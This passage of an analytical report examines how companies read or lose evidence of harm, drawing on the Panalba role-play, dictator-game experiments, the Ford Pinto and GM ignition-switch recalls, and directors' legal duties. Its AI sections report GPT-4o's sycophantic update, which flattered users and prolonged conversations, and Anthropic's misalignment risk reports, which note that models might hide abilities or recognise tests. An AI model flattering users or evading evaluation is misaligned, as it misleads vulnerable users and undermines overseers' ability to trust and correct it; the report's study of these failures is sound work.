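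The role-players also had nothing at stake. Armstrong answers the general charge that role-players lack incentives with a review of ten studies in which paying people hardly improved their forecasts. But a player deciding whether to keep a lethal drug on sale isn't trying to be accurate. A jury experiment he cites elsewhere is more relevant. Researchers led student jurors to believe that their verdicts would decide a real case of academic misconduct, and one of those 12 juries convicted. None of the mock juries, who knew that their verdicts didn't count, convicted. Real consequences therefore changed little there, although 12 juries is a small sample and convicting a student is quite different from killing customers for profit. For Panalba, the missing stakes could bias the result in either direction, because the players had no shares or bonuses to protect and no patients were going to die.

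Players might also have guessed Armstrong's hypothesis, although 90% of those he asked had not. He adds that participants in experiments rarely try to help the researcher and mostly want to look good, which should have led to more recalls. That is a fair reply, but a player who missed the hypothesis could still have read the role sheet as an invitation to act like a hard-nosed director.

Armstrong acknowledges that he does not know whether it is better to ask players what they would do in the role or what they think the real person would do, and he cites a 1984 study in which the choice made a substantial difference. Because a result that changes with the wording deserves less trust, he advises running some sessions each way and writing two descriptions of the situation, whereas the Panalba control boards got one wording and one description.

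Finally, Armstrong ran about 40% of the groups himself. He argues that his control groups decided no differently from those run by other people, but there were so few groups that the comparison could easily miss a gap of 20 percentage points, and everyone used his materials.

### Milgram, then and now

Armstrong drew his hypothesis from Milgram's obedience experiments, and in 1977 he also cited a role-played version of them as evidence that role-play predicts real behavior. The psychologist Don Mixon had 30 people act out Milgram's procedure, and 80% of them went to the top of the shock scale, compared with 65% of Milgram's volunteers. Psychology students whom Milgram asked for a prediction had expected 1% to go that far.

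Researchers have since gone through Milgram's papers at Yale, and the experiments look weaker than they did in 1977. The 65% comes from one of more than twenty versions, and across all of them fewer than half of the volunteers went to the end. On Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. In a 2020 reanalysis of an unpublished breakdown by Milgram's assistant, Gina Perry and three co-authors found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

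Milgram's effect still appeared when Jerry Burger repeated one version of the experiment in 2006. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% were ready to continue, against 82.5% in Milgram's original. The explanation has changed more. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers carried on because they identified with the scientific purpose, and that blunt orders worked worst. Their account fits Panalba in one respect, since nobody ordered the boards to do anything. But Armstrong found that a new role significantly improved the boards' decisions only when the players also saw the social accounting.

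If Perry is right that people do more harm when they suspect the harm isn't real, role-play will overstate the harm they would do in a real situation, because every player knows it isn't real. Mixon's players did go further than Milgram's volunteers, but with 30 people that could be chance.

### Reruns of the case

Armstrong kept running the Panalba role-play until 1988. By then he had 83 control groups from 12 countries, and still none had withdrawn the drug. Of the 83, 76% fought the ban, which implies that about 18 of the 26 groups he added after 1977 did so. Green's Panalba figure comes from the same 83 groups, so it is not a replication.

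Arthur Brief and two colleagues published an independent rerun in 1991, which Armstrong summarises. They asked 44 people to play a board member who could not attend the meeting and had to send in a vote, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When people played the board together, no board withdrew it. If seven members had voted separately at the 39% rate, a majority would have favoured withdrawal about a quarter of the time. Something in the meeting moved people towards keeping the drug. The mock jurors had shifted in a similar way. About half thought the student guilty before they deliberated, but no jury convicted.

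*Social responsibility and stakeholder influence* (King, Hartzel and colleagues, 2010) may be a second rerun. It studied whether technology matters when stakeholders deliberate over high-impact decisions. Even if it counts, there have been only two reruns in almost fifty years. As Armstrong describes it, Brief's rerun supports the finding of no recalls but did not test the stakeholder versions, which matter most to anyone hoping to change what boards do.

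### Codes of ethics or government mandates

In their 2013 *Journal of Business Research* review of experiments on corporate responsibility, Armstrong and Green favour codes of ethics and stakeholder accounting that firms adopt freely. They oppose government mandates for social responsibility, arguing that mandates override people's own plans, misallocate resources and make irresponsible decisions more likely. They think anyone proposing a mandate should have to show that it raises welfare by enough to justify the loss of freedom. Markets and contract and tort law already give some protection.

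The Panalba role-play supports the first half of Armstrong and Green's conclusion, since boards with a stakeholder policy and the matching figures fought the ban far less often. It offers little support for the second half, because no version compared a code with a legal requirement, and 88% of the boards with a stakeholder resolution still kept selling the drug. A regulator and a court forced the real Panalba off the American market. Armstrong and Green could reasonably reply that a ban on an ineffective drug is not the sort of mandate they mean, but that would narrow their conclusion.

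### What carries over to AI companies

A release decision at an AI company usually resembles the Panalba case more than a pay negotiation, because a few insiders decide and the people who might be hurt are not present. Role-play has the least evidence behind it for decisions of this kind, and asking which option was most profitable forecast them at least as well. Role-play is more useful when a company is bargaining with a regulator or watching a competitor, which is some reason to take AI strategy games seriously.

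The role-play percentages should not be applied to AI releases, because they depend on one set of role sheets, a drug with perfect substitutes and deaths that nobody disputed. Anyone who wants a percentage for AI would have to write a new case based on a real release, in at least two versions, and run it with people who know the industry.

The directions of these effects are safer to apply to AI companies than their sizes, though some are better supported than others. The best supported finding is that people are poor judges of what they would do, as the gap between Armstrong's questionnaire answers and his control boards suggests. A safety framework also describes future conduct before any particular model is at stake, so it deserves some discount, though a company that breaks a public promise faces consequences that a questionnaire respondent doesn't. Brief's result suggests that a few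 directors with private doubts may not hold to them in a board meeting. Only Armstrong's groups provide evidence on the effect of combining the stakeholder role with social accounting. The best available guess is still that an AI company's directors would respond more to figures on harm to users if they also thought they answered to those users.

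## How evidence of harm is read, discounted or lost

Every player in the Panalba role-play was given the yearly death toll in writing. Directors of real companies seldom learn about a harm that directly. An engineer or a tester notices something odd, and then a manager, a committee and perhaps a lawyer each decide whether to pass it on and how to word it. Any of them can avoid looking at the evidence, find a reason to doubt it, or pass on a milder version. Economists have studied the first two in laboratories, but what is known about how warnings get lost inside companies comes mostly from investigations after people have died.

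### Choosing not to know

In the dictator game, one person decides how to split some money and the other has no say. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a version with two options: $6 for the dictator and $1 for the other person, or $5 each. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% gave up a dollar to choose the equal split.

Other dictators saw only their own payoffs. A random draw had already determined whether the other person's amounts were the original ones or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was also better for the other person. The dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. Among those playing for the original amounts, who faced the same trade as the first group but could avoid finding out about it, only 38% chose the equal split.

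Another version put two dictators in charge of one recipient, who ended up with $1 only if both chose selfishly, so either could protect the recipient alone. About two-thirds picked the selfish option, compared with about a quarter of dictators who decided by themselves. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), said this was because nobody could single out either person for blame. Members of a recall committee that votes together are similarly hard to blame individually.

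The groups were small, with 19 dictators in the plain version and 32 in the version with the button, but the result has held up. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the button experiment double-blind, so that participants wouldn't worry about what the experimenters thought, and found the same pattern. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice* (2023), pooled 56 such comparisons, covering 6,531 people and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of people avoided the information, and generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with groups who received it automatically, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

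Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to see the facts were about 7 points more generous than people who were shown them without asking. So some of those who choose to look already care about the answer. If the same is true in companies, an optional safety briefing will mostly attract managers who already care about safety and need the briefing least.

These experiments apply when people can choose whether to look at the evidence, nobody will notice if they don't, and they gain by not knowing. They don't explain why the Panalba control boards fought the ban even though they had the social accounting.

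### Doubt as an excuse, and doubt as a reason for care

People who do look at the evidence can still use any uncertainty they find as an excuse. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, first measured how large a donation to charity each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. She then offered lotteries with various odds, some paying the participant and some the charity, and asked how much guaranteed money the participant would accept instead of each one.

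In Exley's experiment, participants discounted lotteries for risk by about the same amount whether the lottery and the certain money both went to them or both went to a charity, so they had no special dislike of risky donations. When they chose between certain money for themselves and a risky donation, they discounted the donation more. When they chose between a certain donation and a risky payment to themselves, they discounted the payment less than before. The odds were the same throughout, so how much participants discounted for risk depended on whether the discount benefited them.

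People in Exley's lotteries knew the odds, but company directors usually don't. The economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors found that ambiguity, where nobody knows the odds, works about as well as known risk as an excuse for not donating. It worked better when people were unsure what the donation would cost than when they were unsure how much good it would do.

The profit a company makes by continuing to sell a product is fairly predictable, but the harm often isn't. Directors who reason like Exley's participants will demand proof of the harm but accept a sales forecast on trust, so outsiders can sometimes check whether a company applied the same standard of evidence to good news as to bad.

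Uncertainty can make people more or less selfish, depending on what they are unsure about. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behaviour* (Andreas Kappes and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes outcome uncertainty from impact uncertainty. A man with a fever who is deciding whether to go to work faces outcome uncertainty if he doesn't know whether he will infect a colleague, and impact uncertainty if he doesn't know how ill an infected colleague would become. Outcome uncertainty made people more selfish, as in the earlier work, but impact uncertainty made them more considerate, both in choices over real money and in imagined decisions about infectious disease. The effect of impact uncertainty grew when the experimenters made it more prominent.

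A plausible reason is that a person facing outcome uncertainty can tell himself nothing will happen, which is harder when he is picturing a frail colleague. Most warnings about products raise outcome uncertainty, such as whether a part caused a crash or whether an attacker would get past the safeguards. A warning that a chatbot will certainly reach millions of people, an unknown number of them fragile, raises uncertainty about how badly people would be hurt, and ought to produce more caution.

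All of this evidence comes from individuals making choices about small sums or imagined situations, with no colleagues, career or launch date to consider. The car industry shows how those factors affect decisions.

### The Pinto in Ford's recall office

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush it and tear it open. Dennis Gioia became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973, not long after business school, and described the job in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). He had arrived at Ford as a critic of big business who hoped to change it from the inside.

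Gioia was overseeing about 100 recall campaigns and sorting a steady flow of new reports. To get through them, he looked for problems that occurred often or had an obvious cause, such as a part that broke. Reports of Pintos catching fire after slow rear-end collisions fitted neither pattern, since there were only a few and no part had failed. After seeing a burned-out Pinto, he brought the matter to the recall group. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. None of them yet knew about Ford's pre-production crash tests, in which fuel tanks had ruptured.

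Gioia later taught his students that Ford had a duty to recall the car, but he wrote of his time in the job, "I remember no strong ethical overtones to the case whatsoever." He explains this with the psychological idea of a script, a mental routine for a familiar situation. A script directs attention to particular features, which for a recall coordinator were frequencies and causes. Gioia thinks his script also screened out emotion, because someone who felt each report fully could not have done the work.

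He wrote this almost twenty years later, and an explanation based on mental routines is kinder to him than some of the alternatives. But he drove a Pinto at the time and later sold it to his sister, which he probably would not have done if he had privately thought it was a firetrap.

The Ford memo behind the best-known version of the Pinto story did not deal with rear-end collisions. In that version, which would make Gioia's account almost irrelevant, Ford's executives compared the cost of a fix, $11 a car, with the cost of burned customers and decided against the fix. *Mother Jones* made the memo famous in 1977. The memo set $137 million in costs against $49.5 million in benefits and valued each of 180 lives at $200,000. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, re-examined it in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for the federal safety regulator, to argue against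 a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the American industry, and the $200,000 came from the regulator's own work.

Schwartz accepted that Ford's managers had known the tank was vulnerable and had passed up cheap improvements when they designed the car. The regulator attributed 27 deaths to rear-end fires in Pintos, far fewer than the hundreds *Mother Jones* had alleged. The Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car, although it did worse than average in rear-end fires. Ford finally recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978.

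Gioia's recall group never got as far as weighing deaths against profits, though people often cite the Pinto as a real-life version of Panalba, in which a board sees a table of both and chooses the profits. The designers, who knew about the crash tests, come closer to the Panalba case, but the recall office did not have their evidence when it first voted.

### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had far more evidence than Gioia's group, and it was spread across more offices. Its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) draws on interviews with more than 200 people.

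GM's ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible, approved the switch in 2002 even though it fell well short of GM's specification. GM fitted it to the Saturn Ion and then the Chevrolet Cobalt, and complaints about stalling followed.

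GM's engineers classed the stalling as a problem of customer convenience because a driver could still steer and brake. They did not realise that the airbags stopped working when the engine cut out. That label explains much of the delay, because GM would have had to fix a safety defect, whereas fixing an inconvenience had to be justified. In 2005 engineers closed an inquiry because no solution offered an "acceptable business case". That December GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings.

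In April 2006 GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved a stronger ignition switch without changing its part number. Investigators later could not work out why the airbag failures stopped with the 2008 models, because on paper the switch was the same. In a 2007 report on an October 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers, a Wisconsin state trooper noted that the ignition was not in the run position and connected this with the airbags' failure to open. GM had the report in its files for years, and nobody there acted on it.

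An outside engineer working for the family of a dead driver found the difference by taking old and new switches apart. The family's lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with it at a deposition in April 2013. GM's recall committee considered the case on 17 December 2013 and asked for more analysis. It ordered a recall on 31 January 2014, nine months after the deposition and almost twelve years after DeGiorgio had approved the switch. By the end of March the recall covered about 2.6 million cars. GM linked 13 deaths to the defect at the time, and the compensation fund it set up eventually accepted 124 death claims.

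Valukas describes habits that people in any large organisation might recognise. Employees told him about the "GM salute", crossed arms with fingers pointing at other people, and the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out. Some staff took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any. A training presentation advised employees to avoid loaded words, such as by writing that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect. That advice may have made sense to a lawyer worried about trials, but it also weakened a warning each time somebody wrote it down.

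The GM salute, a gesture meaning that responsibility belongs to someone else, resembles what Dana and his colleagues found when two dictators shared a decision and each could leave the fair choice to the other. The trooper's report, which nobody opened, resembles another of their experiments, in which dictators could click a button to learn how their choice affected the recipient, and many did not. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann adds, in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, that people can hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. At GM the shared belief was that a stall was merely annoying, and each committee inherited it from the last.

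GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no cover-up and no employee who had traded safety for cost. But in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had concealed the defect from the regulator between about the spring of 2012 and February 2014. Confusion probably explains the first several years but is a poor explanation for the last two.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI went through a faster version of the same process with an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The problem was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI published more about its reasoning than Ford or GM ever volunteered.

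OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers update the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and training it to produce answers that score well. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

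OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. The automated tests of behaviour and ability generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, which compares results from a small share of users given the new version with results from the rest, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls a vibe check, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

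OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts were uneasy about it. It launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The warning sounds less vague in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the launch decision under that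 name. In that case, "sycophancy" became "slightly off" as the concern moved up the company, much as "defect" became "does not perform to design" at GM.

The good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Users' approval had helped to train the flattery into the model, and the A/B test then measured that approval, so a flattering model was always likely to pass. The test also tracked something the business wanted. Four employees told the *Times* that HH's users were more likely to come back every day. The testers' opinion was the only evidence about the flattery that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI overruled it.

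In OpenAI's defence, testers probably find something slightly off in many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every uneasy tester would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often it launched updates despite similar doubts and had no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how strong a signal these doubts were.

OpenAI withdrew the model quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, began restoring an earlier version on Monday and took about 24 hours to finish. The recall therefore took a day or two counting from Sunday, and somewhat longer counting from the testers. OpenAI could move quickly because the fault was embarrassing, easy to reverse and visible to anyone with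 an account, unlike the Pinto's weak fuel tank, which owners could not notice by driving the car.

However, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the flattery that people were mocking online but did less for isolated, heavy users. The harm to some of them later led to lawsuits and, as Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported, a subpoena from 42 state attorneys general.

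OpenAI also had some evidence about those users. Its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They reported in March 2025 that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers considered prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The idea lapsed for months.

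That looks like Exley's asymmetry, with stricter standards for the unwelcome study than for the welcome A/B test. The sceptics were right that the study could not show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. An A/B test avoids this problem by comparing similar groups of users. This one gave good evidence of whether people liked the model, but the question was whether it harmed them.

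*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation after the rollback, mostly attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates, because it had said too little about this one. The commitment to block a launch on qualitative evidence matters most, because it allows testers' concerns to outweigh good metrics.

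### Harm that exists only as an estimate

Flattery shows up in conversations that people can read, but with the most serious risks from AI there may be no incident to examine, only an argument that one is unlikely.

Anthropic makes that argument in its risk reports. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the misalignment it knows about. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on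 the security blog rud.is, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

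The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic and its reviewers thus agreed on the rating but disagreed about why it was right, and the reason matters for the next release. If a model is safe because its training worked, the same training may work again, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that reason weakens with every more capable model. A director who sees only the word "low" can't tell which reason applies, a problem GM's committees also had with the word "convenience".

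METR's reviews of another risk, that AI could automate AI research and speed it up dangerously, show how open the evidence is to interpretation. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the evidence behind a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), "had multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An early warning threshold is meant to prompt action before anyone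 is sure, so a plausible crossing deserves more weight there than it would elsewhere.

Companies can also fail to collect warnings. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August a gap in the automated classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. The company took eleven months to notice it.

None of this means Anthropic's releases were a mistake, since METR's reviewers also thought the danger was low. There is no evidence that anyone at the company deliberately distorted the findings. Exley's participants resolved doubt in their own favor, and they may not have intended to either.

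A rule written in advance can change how a company reads ambiguous evidence by settling whether doubt counts for or against release. For example, OpenAI treats a model as over a danger threshold when testers can't rule that out, and it has promised to block launches on qualitative evidence. But these rules cover particular risks, and most warnings will be like the one about GPT-4o, half-formed and about something no test yet measures. The prediction is that frontier AI companies will read ambiguous warnings in favour of release.

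## Whose interests directors think they must serve

A warning about a product can reach a board intact and still change nothing if the directors think protecting the people at risk is somebody else's job. The control boards in Armstrong's experiment behaved much like this, even when they had figures on the drug's harm to customers. Real directors' views of whom they must serve come partly from the law, or from what they believe the law to be, and the two differ a good deal.

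### What American law asks of directors

More than half of American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges routinely say that directors owe duties "to the corporation and its shareholders". Some rulings seem to put shareholders first. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Henry Ford wanted to use his company's large surplus to benefit customers and workers. The Michigan court ruled against him, saying that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

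Spamann and Fisher (2022), in *Corporate Purpose*, argue that such statements bind directors much less than they seem to. They know of no case anywhere in which a court made a director or manager pay personally for putting other groups ahead of shareholders, and of no recent lawsuit that tried, although shareholders often sue American directors for other reasons. The obstacle is the business judgment rule, under which courts don't second-guess a business decision unless the directors stood to gain from it themselves. A director who recalls a dangerous product can almost always argue that the recall will help the company's reputation in the long run.

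Even the case that critics cite most often, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), ended in a mild ruling. The two men who controlled the classified-ads site craigslist admitted that they didn't think the company should aim to maximise shareholders' wealth. The Delaware judge wrote that directors could not use a particular legal device against eBay, a minority shareholder, to defend such a strategy. He still let the two men keep eBay off the board, and they went on running the site as before.

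Since the *Revlon* ruling of 1986, a board selling the company has had a strict duty to get the best price for shareholders. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, also thinks it is dangerous to pretend that directors may treat other groups' welfare as an end in itself, since only shareholders elect them. But he disagrees with Spamann and Fisher mainly about what directors should aim at. On either view, a board that withdraws a harmful product has little to fear from a court.

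In one example, Spamann and Fisher describe a company that knows a new chemical is toxic long before any regulator does, which is very close to the situations in this field. They think the company should handle the chemical safely, and they point out that no Delaware court has ever had to decide whether a board may pollute for profit.

### Rose's experiment with serving directors

In *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007), Jacob Rose gave similar choices to 34 serving directors of Fortune 200 companies, among the largest in the United States. Seventeen decided as company directors and the other 17 as partners in a private firm. One choice was whether to cut emissions of an unregulated toxin, and another was whether to save an old forest.

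Two of the 17 people deciding as directors (12%) voted to cut the toxin, compared with 14 of the 17 partners (82%). For the forest, the figures were one (6%) and seven (41%). Nearly everyone in the director group cited their legal duty. The one exception was a social responsibility officer, whose job was to consider people outside the company.

The toxin result is too lopsided to attribute to chance, even in such a small experiment. The forest result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 4% of the time.

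The two groups differed in more than whom they served. Partners in an ordinary partnership are personally liable for the firm's debts, so a partner could vote to cut the toxin because he feared losing his house in a lawsuit. That fear explains little about decisions on the forest, so the forest case is better evidence that the role itself mattered, even though its results are weaker.

Partners also spend their own money, whereas a director who saves a forest spends other people's and may think he has no right to, even if the courts would allow it. Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in 1970, writing that executives who pursue social goals at shareholders' expense in effect impose taxes that nobody elected them to impose. The argument has some force for the forest but much less for a toxin that regulators haven't dealt with. As Spamann and Fisher note, regulators'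 silence about something they have barely noticed doesn't mean that voters approve of it. Friedman himself expected companies to respect "ethical custom" as well as the law.

It is unclear whether Rose's directors sincerely misunderstood the law or cited it because it was convenient. Exley's participants used risk as an excuse when it suited them, and a legal duty would serve just as well. A third group, told before voting that no court would hold them liable for cutting the toxin, would have helped separate the two explanations. A short briefing from a lawyer might change a lot of votes if the directors were mistaken, but if they wanted an excuse, they would probably find another.

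Rose's results answer one objection to the Panalba role-play, that management students can't stand in for directors. Serving directors of very large companies, acting as directors, mostly voted to take no action on a known toxin. Their choice was still hypothetical, and they did not have to consider a real company's lawyers, press office or neighbours.

### Values, roles and the person one answers to

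Directors differ in how they interpret their duty. *Shareholders and Stakeholders* (Adams, Licht and Sagiv, 2010) surveyed all the resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's public companies. It received answers from 502 directors and 126 chief executives or their deputies, roughly a third of those asked. Sweden was useful because its unions appoint some directors, who owe the company the same legal duties as everyone else on the board.

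The questionnaire used real court cases with the names removed. One was *Dodge v. Ford*. In another, the owner of the Chicago Cubs baseball team refused to install lights for night games because he thought they would harm the neighbourhood, and an American court let him. In a third, a British court stopped a newspaper company from giving its redundant workers more than the law required. The researchers left a fourth case, about creditors, out of their overall score because the answers to it didn't fit the pattern of the others.

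Ordinary directors and chief executives sided with shareholders against consumers, employees and the community. Union directors sided with employees, but on average they also put shareholders ahead of consumers and the community, by a narrower margin. Swedish directors would therefore have installed the stadium lights that an American court allowed the Cubs not to install.

Personal values explained 21% of the variation in the answers. Directors who cared more about power, achievement and independence leaned towards shareholders, and those who cared more about equality and the welfare of all people leaned the other way. Being a union director explained another 16%. Owning shares in a company on whose board they sat made no detectable difference, although the researchers usually knew only whether a director held shares, not how many.

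The last question was whether the company should post a philosophy on its website that was devoted to shareholders or one that also included other groups. Every group of respondents preferred the broader one, including the directors who had just favoured shareholders in the individual cases. American chief executives later made a similar choice in public. In 2019 their association, the Business Roundtable, promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities, and listed shareholders last (Lipton 2024, *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*). The Swedish answers are a reason not to infer much about decisions from such a statement. Interviews have the same weakness. In a 1989 study cited by Adams and colleagues, most directors of large American companies said they felt more accountable to stakeholders than to shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with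 how Rose's directors voted.

Adams and Licht have since extended the survey to 1,100 directors from 55 countries (*Shareholderism Around the World*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Directors' attitudes varied with their own values and the culture they grew up in, but not significantly with whether a country had a common law or civil law tradition. Directors working outside their home country were more inclined to consider groups other than shareholders. Adams and Licht conclude that rewriting directors' duties may have limited effect. But comparing two broad legal traditions is a crude test, and a specific new duty could still have an effect.

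This can be reconciled with Rose's finding that directors changed their votes with their position. The Swedish directors all worked under the same company law, so the law couldn't explain the differences between them, whereas Rose compared two positions with different obligations. A director's role may well determine their default view, and their values how far they depart from it.

Neither study made directors answer to anyone for their choice. Arthur Brief, Janet Dukerich and Lucinda Doran studied that kind of accountability in *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Management* (1991), the source of the independent rerun of the Panalba case. They found that people's choices followed the known views of the person they answered to more closely than their own values. A conscientious director who reports to a chairman with firm opinions about the launch date may therefore vote much like a less conscientious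 one. Directors answered the Swedish survey in private, so it probably overstates how much their values affect decisions in a boardroom.

### Adding a stakeholder clause

If directors rely on the rules to decide whose interests to serve, changing the rules should change what they do. Fischer, Goerg and Hamann (2014), in *Cui Bono, Benefit Corporation?*, tested this at the University of Bonn with 293 people, nearly all students or graduates. They chose Germany partly because its corporate governance code already calls for managers to consider employees, customers and the general public.

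In each of ten rounds, a participant divided 10,000 "Taler" (€12.50) between a company's owner and a charity that stood for the general public. In one version, the owner decided. In the others, a manager on a fixed wage decided for the owner, after reading that German law didn't bind managers to the shareholder's expectations. Some of these managers also read a sentence from the code, under which a manager runs the company "in the interest of the stakeholders (e.g. shareholders, employees, customers, general public)".

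The researchers also varied job security. Some managers kept their jobs for all ten rounds. Others competed with two rivals, and the shareholder picked one of the three each round after seeing how the managers hired earlier had divided the money. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid out that round's money, including the donation.

| Who decided | Stakeholder clause | Average gift | Median gift |
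|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No | 962 | 335 |
| Manager with a secure job | No | 5,407 | 6,178 |
| Manager with a secure job | Yes | 3,925 | 3,200 |
| Manager competing to be hired | No | 2,126 | 709 |
| Manager competing to be hired | Yes | 1,654 | 137 |

The clause didn't raise giving in either setting. Among managers with secure jobs, those who read it gave less, and a drop that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Fischer and colleagues suggest that listing shareholders first may have reminded managers of them. By that reasoning, the Business Roundtable's statement, which lists shareholders last, would be less likely to reduce giving.

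Competition had a much larger effect. Shareholders tended not to rehire managers who had given a lot to charity, so managers gave less. Although everyone had read that managers weren't bound by the shareholder's expectations, more than half of the competing managers said afterwards that managers felt bound by them, compared with about one in ten of those with secure jobs. In the last round, when managers could no longer lose their jobs, half of the hired managers gave away the whole 10,000, so they had apparently wanted to be more generous all along.

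Owners in Bonn also gave the least of any group, the reverse of what Rose found with his partners. The use of real money probably explains part of the difference, since Rose's partners gave up nothing when they voted to cut the toxin. The managers were also less generous than they appear. A manager with a secure job earned 3,000 Taler in all, while the shareholder could receive up to 10,000, so sending money to charity was also a way to narrow that gap.

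### Why the clause failed in Bonn and worked for Panalba

Armstrong got a very different result from a similar sentence: far fewer of the boards that read it fought the ban.

The most likely reason for the difference is what the players believed before they read the clause. Armstrong's control boards behaved as if they served shareholders, so a policy that widened their duty could change their decisions. The Bonn managers had already read that they were free to ignore the shareholder, and those with secure jobs gave away more than half the money without any clause, so adding a stakeholder duty could not change much.

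Armstrong's stakeholder boards also knew how much harm fighting the ban would do to customers, including deaths. In Bonn, a charity stood in for the general public. Nobody learned its name until the end, and if it got nothing, no one was worse off than before. Many people who feel no duty to donate would still feel a duty to stop poisoning their customers, so the clause's failure in Bonn is only weak evidence that a similar clause would fail when a product is killing people.

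The effect of competition is harder to dismiss. Panalba players could not lose their jobs over their votes, whereas real shareholders elect directors and can replace them, and boards appoint chief executives with that in mind. Armstrong's stakeholder boards therefore show how a new duty can change decisions when nobody punishes the people who follow it.

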